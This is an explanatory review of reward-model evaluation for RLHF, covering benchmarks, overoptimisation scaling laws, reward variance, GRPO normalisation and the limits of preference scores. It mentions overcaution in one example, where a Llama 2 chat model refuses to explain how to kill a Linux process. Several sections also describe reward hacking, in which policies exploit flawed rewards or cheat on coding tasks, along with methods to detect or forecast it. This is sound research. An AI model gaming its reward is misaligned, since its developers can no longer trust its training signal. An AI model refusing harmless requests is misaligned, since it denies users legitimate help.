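RewardBench was released without evidence that its scores predicted training results, and Lambert and colleagues called finding such evidence a crucial next step. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) provided some in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They trained language models with nine different reward models and looked for tests requiring less compute that would have predicted the results.

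The benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two parts. The first consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena on responses by 20 well-known models. The second has 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following. For each prompt, one language model wrote 32 responses, and the reward model has to tell the right ones from the wrong ones. The wrong responses are the language model's own mistakes, written in the same style as its correct answers, whereas RewardBench contains many errors that someone put in deliberately. Length doesn't help identify the correct responses, since a baseline that chooses by length alone is right in 46% of pairs, and in 31% when the responses are programs.

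For the training experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from the arena. Each reward model scored all 128,000 responses, and the researchers used its scores to build a separate set of preference pairs. In each pair, the chosen response had the highest score, and the rejected response came from a randomly drawn rank that was the same for every reward model. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the Llama model on each set with DPO, which produced nine policies. Any difference between these policies, apart from noise, therefore had to come from the reward models. Over six days in September 2024, arena visitors cast 12,190 votes on the nine policies and three unaltered Llama models.

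| Reward model used for training | Arena rating | 95% interval | Accuracy on PPE's checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 61% |
| None (the starting model) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | – |
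| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 61% |

The best policy gained 38 points, so by the arena's formula it would beat the starting model about 55% of the time. The unaltered Llama with 70 billion parameters was 50 points ahead of the starting model, which corresponds to 57%. Four of the nine policies scored below the starting model, but their intervals overlap with its interval, so they may have been no worse. The interval for ArmoRM's policy also overlaps with the starting model's. The other four reward models clearly improved the policy. The researchers had picked all nine for being popular, recent and highly placed on RewardBench.

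A reward model's size was a poor guide to how well it did. The one with 340 billion parameters finished last, and InternLM's smaller reward model did better than its larger one. Several of the paper's authors had worked on the project that produced the two winners, but the voting was blind, which gives some protection against bias. Correcting for style reduced the best gain only from 38 points to 32.

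The researchers then compared these ratings with the reward models' scores on tests that take little compute. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. Accuracy on individual arena votes predicted the ratings best, and Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. How well a reward model ranked the 20 well-known models had almost no relation to the ratings. As with LLM judges, an average over many responses can hide wrong verdicts on individual pairs, and DPO trains on individual pairs.

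These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With nine reward models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also tried many combinations of metric and prompt type, so the highest correlations are probably partly due to luck. Because arena votes were used in both the benchmark and the final ranking, the experiment shows only that a reward model which predicts arena votes can train a policy that wins them. If visitors vote for a persuasive mistake, both measures will count it as a success. PPE's checkable answers are less exposed to this problem. They predicted the ratings less well than the votes did, but correcting the ratings for style did not weaken their correlation, whereas it slightly weakened the correlation for the votes.

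RewardBench's negative correlation has at least two possible causes. One is that the nine reward models were all selected from among high scorers on RewardBench, and within a narrow range of scores, chance differences can reverse a ranking that would hold across a wider range of quality. The other is that developers had begun to optimize for the benchmark. Malik and colleagues describe the Skywork training data as a selection of existing preference pairs meant to produce very high benchmark scores, and training with either Skywork reward model did not improve the policy. Malik's team also found that RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less on other developers' reward models than on the team's own, and suggested that some developers may have fitted their models to the first version.

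### Choosing responses and training a policy

Malik and colleagues tested their benchmark, RewardBench 2, against both main uses of a reward model. For best-of-N, an instruction-tuned model, Tülu 3 8B SFT, generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests covering mathematics, code, factual questions, reasoning, instruction-following and open-ended chat. Each of 113 reward models rated the responses, and the team graded the one it rated highest for each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and its average result across the seven tests was 0.87. The factuality section was the best single predictor, and the mathematics section strongly predicted results in mathematics and code.

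The team chose Tülu 3 8B SFT over stronger models they had tried. Too many of the stronger models' 16 responses were correct, so it made little difference which one the reward model picked. The 0.87 therefore describes a favourable case, in which the model generating the responses is often wrong but also often right. The wide range of reward models also helps, because a correlation is easier to find when some of them are very bad.

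For training, the team ran PPO with 17 reward models, using the same Tülu model as the starting policy. They chose reward models that used the same tokeniser as the policy, because mixing tokenisers is complicated to implement. The team had deliberately made three of the 17 bad by reversing the labels in their training data. The best-of-N and PPO averages in the table come from different sets of tests, so only figures within a column are comparable.

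| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on a Tülu model, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on a Tülu model, with reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on a Tülu model, with Skywork data only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

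The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO. Training with the worst reward model lowered that to 38.0, so the benchmark identifies reward models that would badly degrade a policy. Among the nine well-matched reward models, however, the benchmark score made no visible difference. Their scores spanned 19 points, but the policies trained with them finished within 1.2 points of one another, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. All nine policies did about as well as Tülu 3 8B DPO, which was trained on the same kind of preference data and averaged 60.3.

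The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and were the best at picking responses, but they were among the worst for training. The one that scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 had the highest best-of-16 average, yet PPO with it raised the policy's score by less than half a point. Without the three reward models with reversed labels, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result across the other 14 is about −0.7. The most accurate reward models happened to be the ones that suited the policy least, so this correlation doesn't mean that accuracy does harm.

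The mismatched models in this experiment, Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, come from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B. They differ only in their post-training, which the Allen Institute for AI did for the first and Meta did for the second. This difference alone removed most of the benefit of PPO, and changing the strength of the KL penalty did not restore the lost benefit. The four other sets of benchmark scores the team collected, from RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two parts of PPE, would have misled a developer in the same way. The two reward models trained only on Skywork data started from the right model but learned from different prompts than those used in PPO, and they caused a smaller drop.

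Malik and colleagues don't explain the effect they identified, but another of their experiments may offer a clue. They had reward models rank responses from eight language models to the same 977 prompts, and found that a reward model slightly favours text from the model it was built on, or from that model's close relatives. A reward model built on Llama Instruct may therefore reward a Tülu policy partly for sounding like Llama Instruct, which would do little to improve its mathematics. But nobody has shown that this is the cause.

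It is also unclear how far the finding extends. In the PPE experiment, InternLM2-7B-Reward came from a different model family than the Llama policy and still produced the third-best result. That experiment used DPO, in which a reward model only judges responses that the starting model has already written. Under PPO, it has to keep scoring new responses as the policy changes, and a poor match may cause problems then. The two experiments also measured quality differently, one with votes and the other with standard tests, so comparing them can't settle the question.

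The benchmarks agree on which two reward models are worst, but considerably less on the order of the others. Across the 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlate at 0.96 with scores on RM-Bench and at 0.89 with accuracy on PPE's human votes. Much of that agreement comes from the three reward models with reversed labels. Two of them take the bottom two places on every benchmark, while the third ranks in the middle on PPE's human votes. Without the three, the correlations fall to about 0.8 and 0.5.

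### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Benchmark accuracy might also predict so little because a reward model can pick the right response for a bad reason. This is hard to check with an ordinary reward model, which outputs only a number. A generative reward model writes out a reason before its verdict, so one can at least read it. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who froze during a presentation and asks for comfort. One response is sympathetic and happens to contain a bulleted list, while the other is cold and clinical. A generative reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic response, but the reason it gives is that bullet points are easier to scan. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write more bullet points.

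The researchers began with two open models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each as the reward model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The policy wrote a response, the reward model compared it with a fixed response from another model, and the policy earned +1 for a win and −1 otherwise. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy's results on other tests improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

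The team then measured how often a correct verdict came with an unsound reason. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair and checked whether the reward model's explanation named the same decisive difference. On HelpSteer3, a set of pairs with written comments by human judges, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed the check, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Counting only correct verdicts with sound reasons lowers RRM-32B's score from 74.7% to 30.6%. Qwen3-14B scores 44.5% on the same measure.

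Across the reward models that the team used for training, plain accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.366 with the policies' average results, while the stricter score had a correlation of 0.947. The stricter score also correlated more strongly on the other two benchmarks, at 0.924 compared with 0.382 on RewardBench 2 and 0.963 compared with 0.220 on PPE's human votes.

These figures appear to come from seven reward models, and one of them, RRM-32B, accounts for much of the contrast. Lai and colleagues print the results for the other six, so the correlations can be recalculated without it. Plain accuracy then reaches about 0.81 on HelpSteer3 and about 0.65 on each of the other two benchmarks, while the stricter score reaches 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92. The stricter score is still the better predictor on all three, but plain accuracy no longer looks useless. The full comparison mainly shows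 that the stricter score identified the one reward model that failed badly, and plain accuracy did not. Catching such a failure may well be the most valuable thing a test can do for a developer, although a single case is weak evidence that the stricter score would do so reliably.

For RewardBench 2 and PPE, Gemini wrote the reference explanations knowing which response was supposed to win, and it had to justify that result even when the two responses hardly differed. Two people can also prefer the same response for different good reasons, and the check may count one of them as unsound. Lai and colleagues reply that strong models rarely fail the check, which suggests that the reasons are fairly objective. It could also mean that strong models explain things much as Gemini does. Gemini agreed closely with human annotators, but the validation covered only 53 examples.

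A better test of the idea is whether training a reward model to give sound reasons improves the policy. The team trained some generative reward models by rewarding every correct verdict, and others by rewarding correct verdicts only when the reasons passed the check. With 14-billion-parameter reward models, the share of unsound reasons on HelpSteer3 rose from 40% to 47% under the first method and fell to 29% under the second. The policy's average score rose from 53.9 to 59.4 after training with the first kind of reward model, and to 61.7 with the second. The difference was similar with 8-billion-parameter reward models.

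However, those averages combine very different results. With the best reward model, the policy improved greatly on three tests of open-ended conversation (from 26.5 to 60.2 on Arena-Hard, for example), but did slightly worse than before training on all five tests of mathematics, science, code and following precise instructions. "Downstream performance" in this study therefore mostly means performance in conversation. In Malik and colleagues' experiment it meant the average over a set of standard tests, so a benchmark that predicts downstream performance in one study may not predict it in the other.

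### What a benchmark score is good for

A very low benchmark score is a good reason to reject a reward model, but a moderate score is not, at least for PPO. A reward model that scored 50% on RewardBench 2 trained as good a policy as one that scored 69%. For best-of-N, it makes sense to pick a reward model with a high score, preferably in the domain where it will be used. The choice matters less as the policy improves, because more of its responses are already correct.

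For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the data and training settings of a high-scoring reward model to a model from the policy's own line, instead of downloading the high-scoring model itself. In their experiments with 120 reward models, combining the Tülu and Skywork preference data gave a better average score than either alone, whatever the starting model. Two passes through the data sometimes beat the customary single pass. Starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct instead of the 8B version added about 3 points, although a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored higher than one built on the 70-billion-parameter Tülu. With a Tülu starting model, combining the data raised the benchmark score from about 60 to 68 but hardly improved the policy trained by PPO, whereas matching the reward model to the policy made a measurable difference in these experiments.

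A developer can also build a small benchmark from the policy about to be trained. Frick and colleagues designed the second part of PPE so that others could repeat it with their own tests. The policy writes 32 responses to each of several hundred prompts with checkable answers, and the reward model picks the response it scores highest from the first one, the first two, and so on up to all 32. The share of correct picks keeps rising when the reward model is finding good responses. If the share rises and then falls, the larger choice is giving the reward model more chances to overrate a wrong response. On responses by Claude 3 Haiku, InternLM2-7B-Reward's share of correct picks peaked at 57% and was 46% with all 32 responses. The categories where a reward model does worst deserve particular attention, since in the PPE experiment its results there predicted the arena ratings better than its average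 did, perhaps because a policy in training can exploit whatever its reward model judges badly.

Reward models can be tested on benchmarks before training, but nearly all of these benchmarks measure only how often the better response gets the higher score. Reinforcement learning also depends on reward variance, which is how far apart a reward model's scores are for the responses the policy currently produces. Two reward models with the same accuracy can differ widely in reward variance. Once benchmarks have narrowed the candidates, a short training run with two or three of them will therefore be more informative than another benchmark.

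## Why can a more accurate reward model train a worse policy?

A benchmark measures how well a reward model ranks responses that have already been collected, but the reward model also has to score new responses that the policy learns to write during training. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) calls the resulting problem objective mismatch, a term from model-based reinforcement learning. In that field, an agent learns to predict how its surroundings will react and uses the predictions to choose its actions, but the most accurate predictor isn't always the one that helps the agent most with its task.

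In RLHF, developers fit the reward model to a fixed set of response pairs, use it to train the policy, which moves the policy's responses away from those in the set, and then evaluate the policy with tests used in neither step. In a position paper with no experiments of its own, Lambert and Calandra point out that practitioners connect these stages by assuming that the model is improving as long as the reward is rising. One of their examples is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, that is, stop a program. If "kill" appeared mostly in dangerous requests in the training data, a reward model could score that refusal highly and still do well on its test set.

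Training can produce a poor policy when the reward model's scores are wrong for the responses the policy ends up writing, or when they are right but so close together that the policy hardly changes.

### Overoptimisation

Human labels are too expensive for the many measurements needed to track quality throughout training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its score as the true quality of a response. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, and optimised a policy against each proxy with PPO or best-of-N. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept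 rising.

They plotted the gold score against a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Two curves fitted the results:

best-of-N: gain in gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, a describes how fast quality improves at the start, and b how fast the improvement wears off. For best-of-N, nobody has to measure the KL divergence, because it follows from N:

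KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

If a = 1 and b = 0.3, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) ≈ 1.67, which corresponds to N of about 43.

| N | KL | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

With these constants, choosing from a thousand responses gives no better result than choosing from five. The researchers settled on the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, then ran an experiment with N up to 60,000. The curve still fitted, which is much better evidence than if they had fitted it after the larger experiment.

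The reinforcement learning curve bends more gently. With the same constants, it would peak at d = 10.3, a KL divergence of about 106. The constants differ between the methods, but PPO does use far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL limit chosen for one method is not suitable for the other.

Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because of responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the scores cannot explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, both normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the gold score, on average by half as much as the proxy score.

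Accuracy is still useful. Larger proxies and more data both led to higher gold scores, and there was weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs were equally robust, regardless of their size or the amount of data. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, presumably because it started out better, but the quality of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

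The experiment's main limitation is the gold reward model. It has the same architecture as the proxies, so they may share weaknesses that don't show up in the gold score. It also leaves out the errors people make when they label. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study accepted more wrong answers after the policy was trained, and a gold reward model trained on such evaluators' judgments would have scored this as an improvement.

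### How far the scaling laws hold

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. The curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fit these results with half the error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not fix the problem, and may have made it worse.

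Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and any given response is relevant to a prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can improve average quality by more than

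σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The two terms inside the minimum are separate limits, one set by the KL budget and the other by the data. A policy with a KL budget of K can do roughly as well as picking the best of e^K responses. The expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution grows like √(2 log n), so the KL limit grows like √(2K). The data limit exists because M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses and give no information about the rest.

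To test the rule, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold score that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for M itself. The difference between the first two was statistically clear only for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. With either formula, returns diminish very quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the square root of the logarithm by only 1.4.

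The rule also suggests that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. A developer who already knows a good stopping point for one dataset can use this to estimate the stopping point for a larger one. The rule doesn't give the first stopping point, because p is unknown, and Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to find each peak in their experiments. They tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates reinforcement learning, but trained no policies and used no human labels.

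### Accurate scores that are too close together

Overoptimisation sets in late, after a policy has improved. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the start of training, when a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy for a different reason. It examines reward variance, the average squared difference between a response's score and the policy's mean score for that prompt.

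Suppose a policy gives three responses, ordered from worst to best, probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. An accurate reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. It ranks every pair correctly, but its reward variance is only 0.00004. A flawed reward model scores them 0, 1 and 0.9. It swaps the best two, but its reward variance is 0.24.

Policy gradient methods such as PPO raise or lower a response's log-odds at a rate that depends on its probability times the gap between its score and the mean. (This is exact when every response has its own adjustable parameter.) The worst response's log-odds fall at a rate of 0.5 × 0.006 = 0.003 under the accurate reward model and 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245 under the flawed one, about 80 times as fast. If training is short, the flawed reward model produces the better policy. If training goes on long enough without a KL penalty, the policy trained with the flawed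 model always gives the second-best response, and the one trained with the accurate model overtakes it.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance of the starting policy)^(−1/3)

This applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. In the example, the variances differ by a factor of about 5,500, so the minimum time differs by a factor of about 18. The proof covers ordinary language models, which use a softmax (a function that turns scores into probabilities) to choose each token, but it assumes infinitely small training steps and exact gradients. Real training estimates gradients from samples.

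Two further theorems assume a simpler setting in which every response has its own parameter. The first shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that gets nearly every pair wrong, provided the inaccurate model gives a very high score to one good response. The second shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to the responses that one policy tends to write but not to those of another. That might contribute to the effect of mismatched model families in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, though nobody has tested it there. Small gaps between scores don't affect best-of-N, which simply picks the highest-scoring response, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

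For the main experiment, the researchers trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth kept the true reward's ranking of responses but shrank the differences between their scores.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
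|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of training prompts with the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the learned reward models beat training on the true scores, but with longer training the gains from learned models levelled off sooner and risked a decline. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation,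 at 0.94.

These correlations rest on a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. The five ordinary models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own responses, so the two effects can't be separated among them. The argument that variance is a separate cause therefore depends on the theory and the squeezed scores. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own score the most, but without a corresponding increase in the true reward.

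Some wrong scores can help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that a policy can get stuck on a mediocre response because it already writes that response often. In their example, three responses have true scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. Training on these scores at first raises the log-odds of the middle response slightly faster than those of the best one. If a reward model wrongly scores the middle response 0, only the best response gains. The proofs again assume exact gradients and a single prompt. Shang and colleagues then designed versions of ranking accuracy that weight each error by the harm it is expected to do in training. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

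### Does normalising the scores solve the problem?

In preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues, multiplying the scores by a constant to spread out values like 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 didn't change the pattern. They had already put all their reward models on a common scale. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular alternative to PPO, normalises scores separately for each prompt. It draws a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

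Dividing by the standard deviation works in the three-response example. The accurate scores have a standard deviation of 0.0066 and become −0.9, 0.6 and 2.1, while the flawed ones become −1.0, 1.0 and 0.8. Training with the accurate reward model now raises the probability of the best response about two and a half times as fast as training with the flawed one. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division on theoretical grounds. The division in effect adapts the training step size to each prompt.

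But the example assumes the scores are exact. Suppose each one contains an error of 0.01 unrelated to quality. Dividing by 0.0066 magnifies that error to about 1.5, as large as the gap between neighbouring responses. With the flawed reward model, the same error would become 0.02.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports this effect in practice. Not dividing by the standard deviation improved results when rewards were noisy and finely graded, but made little difference in mathematics, where the reward was exactly 0 or 1. The effect was more severe in a search task in *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025). When all the responses in a group deserved the same reward, the only variance left was sampling noise of about 0.00001. Normalisation inflated this variance to 1, and training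 failed. Subtracting the mean without dividing fixed the problem. *RAGEN-2* (2026) supports this with a proof that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum error in GRPO's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

Razin and colleagues also ran GRPO, and *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) cites their work as experimental evidence that low variance slows that algorithm too. So normalisation compensates for low variance only when the scores are nearly free of error. For real reward models, we should probably measure how large the differences between scores are relative to their noise, which ranking accuracy doesn't capture.

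### What the remedies achieve

The KL penalty is the standard protection against overoptimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like stopping training early, and at any given KL distance from the initial policy, the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and other developers find the penalty useful. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of NVIDIA models, recommends it when RLHF collapses early in training.

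Wang and colleagues also compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters by using them to train the same policy. With the smallest reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer responses, and training needed a KL penalty and normalised scores to stay stable. Normalisation helps because a Bradley-Terry reward model has no maximum score, so a few extreme values can disrupt training. With the largest, response length was much more stable, and training needed neither the penalty nor normalisation. The resulting policy also scored about 3% higher on a mathematics competition test than the one trained with the smallest. Using a larger reward model takes more compute, but it is supported by direct evidence from trained policies, which many more sophisticated proposals lack.

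An ensemble consists of several reward models trained separately. The policy gets a high reward only if they agree, for example because the developer uses the lowest of their scores. If three reward models give a strange response 2.0, 1.8 and −1.0, the average is still about 0.9, but using the lowest score discourages the policy from giving that response. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, lists ensembles as a practical way to account for uncertainty, and Lambert and Calandra describe the benefit as partial. Ensembles can't catch a mistake that all their members share. If every member learned from the same labels that longer is better, they will all give a padded answer a high score.

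Collecting new labels addresses the cause more directly. Developers pause the training, collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, and fit a new reward model before they continue. Gao and colleagues calculated from their reinforcement learning curve that dividing a distance d into k such rounds should add b·d·log k to the gold score. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. They didn't run this experiment. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it must fail when the rounds become very short.

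Razin and colleagues' table supports the idea, at least for the start of training. Replacing public comparisons with comparisons of the policy's own responses doubled the reward variance and raised accuracy on those responses from 58.7% to 66.0%. A reward model trained with the new comparisons for 75% of its prompts did almost as well as one trained only on them, and kept much more of its accuracy on UltraFeedback. A developer with a limited budget may therefore not need to replace all of the public comparisons.

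Some newer methods change the reward model instead. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared its own method with several others, using a 1-billion-parameter policy and a gold reward model. Three of the other reward models did about equally well in best-of-N, but with two of them the gold score soon fell under PPO. The paper's own method stayed stable under both best-of-N and PPO. This is a good reason not to rely on best-of-N as a low-compute substitute for testing with PPO, since best-of-N only tests responses that the starting policy can already write.

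*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lets the reward model adapt during training by giving it access to the policy's internal activations. In one example, a reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies, and the policy exploited this flaw. The activations for eight responses that exploited it looked clearly different from those for eight normal responses. This suggests that activations could provide a warning signal, but sixteen responses are too few to show how often it would raise a false alarm.

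### Can anyone predict when to stop?

A developer with a gold reward model can stop training when the gold score starts to fall. Without one, a developer can watch the proxy's score, the training loss and the KL divergence, but the first two look normal throughout. *EvalStop* (2026) points out that the loss keeps falling or stays level whether or not the policy is exploiting the reward model. It proposes interrupting training regularly for an outside evaluation and stopping when the results get worse. In a simulated workload, evaluating after every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%. However, the evaluation is also a substitute for the true reward, so if it favours long or persuasive answers, this method will stop training too late or not at all.

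*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) comes closer to doing without a true reward. It decides when to stop training by using an automatic detector of reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, stopping on the detector's signal gave better win rates than a standard reward model with a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, so the result shows that the detector can find a good stopping point by GPT-4's standards, which may differ from people's. The detector also needs a run in progress, so it can't predict how long to train.

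*SimHack* (2026) predicts in advance when reward hacking will become detectable by simulating how a policy's behaviour will develop under a given training recipe. The data came from 325 training runs on programming problems, covering 33 recipes, and took about 9,000 GPU hours to collect. The median error was 11.3% of the true onset time. A good forecast had to account for the recipe as well as how often the starting policy already cheated. For example, hacking began sooner when more responses were sampled for each prompt.

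But these were coding tasks, in which the researchers could detect cheating and record when it began, and a preference reward model for poems or advice provides no such record. No method has yet been shown to predict, before training and without a trusted measure of quality, how far developers can safely optimize a policy against a new preference reward model. They still have to save checkpoints throughout training and have people, or a judge they trust more than the reward model, compare them.

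## What does a single preference score leave out?

A single score per response fully described the preferences of Gao and colleagues' gold reward model, but it is far from obvious that such a score can describe a person's. The usual justification is a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern from the 1940s, by which a single utility function can represent someone's preferences if they meet a few conditions. Lambert argues in his lecture on preference data that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, although he offers little data.

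The Bradley-Terry model makes four assumptions about a labeller:

- They can compare any two responses.
- Their choices are transitive, so if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C.
- Their taste stays the same while they label.
- The chance of an unexpected choice depends only on the gap between the two scores, and not on what the responses are like.

### What labeller agreement says about the ceiling

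If labellers disagree, no reward model can predict all their choices. In Ouyang and colleagues' work on InstructGPT, labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers who supplied their training data 72% of the time, and the choices of other labellers 70% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers only about 63% of the time.

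The highest accuracy a reward model could reach may be above the 73% rate at which labellers agree, depending on how their disagreement is spread across pairs. If two labellers choose independently, and each picks the more popular response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If all pairs are equally hard, 73% agreement means that p is about 0.84, so a perfect reward model would match a single label 84% of the time. But if 46% of the pairs are obvious and the rest are coin tosses, the ceiling is 73%. Any other mixture falls in between. InstructGPT's reward models may therefore have been anywhere from almost perfect to 12 points below the ceiling. Collecting several labels for each pair would narrow this down, but it would cost more.

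This ceiling applies only to tests against people's labels. It doesn't limit accuracy on benchmarks with checkable answers, such as most of RewardBench 2.

### Ties, changing tastes and uneven noise

Many people don't have a strict ranking to report. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, 252 participants compared motives in pairs and could call two of them equally important. About 46% did so at least once while remaining consistent, and only 11% gave a strict order that never changed. An interface with no option for a tie, such as Anthropic's eight-point scale, forces people like this to favor one response even when they consider the two equal.

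The Bradley-Terry model represents indifference fairly well, because two equal scores predict a 50% split. It works less well for options that are hard to compare. Suppose one goldfish poem is funny and the other is moving, and a reader cannot say which is better. If the poems were exactly equal in value, correcting a typo in the funny one would make the reader prefer it, but most readers would probably remain undecided.

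The same poems also cast doubt on the assumption about noise. Suppose readers split evenly between the funny poem and the moving one, but prefer the funny poem to a copy of it with a typo 98% of the time, because the typo is the only difference. The Bradley-Terry model then has to predict that the moving poem also beats the misspelt copy 98% of the time. The problem is general, because small differences are easier to judge between similar responses than between dissimilar ones.

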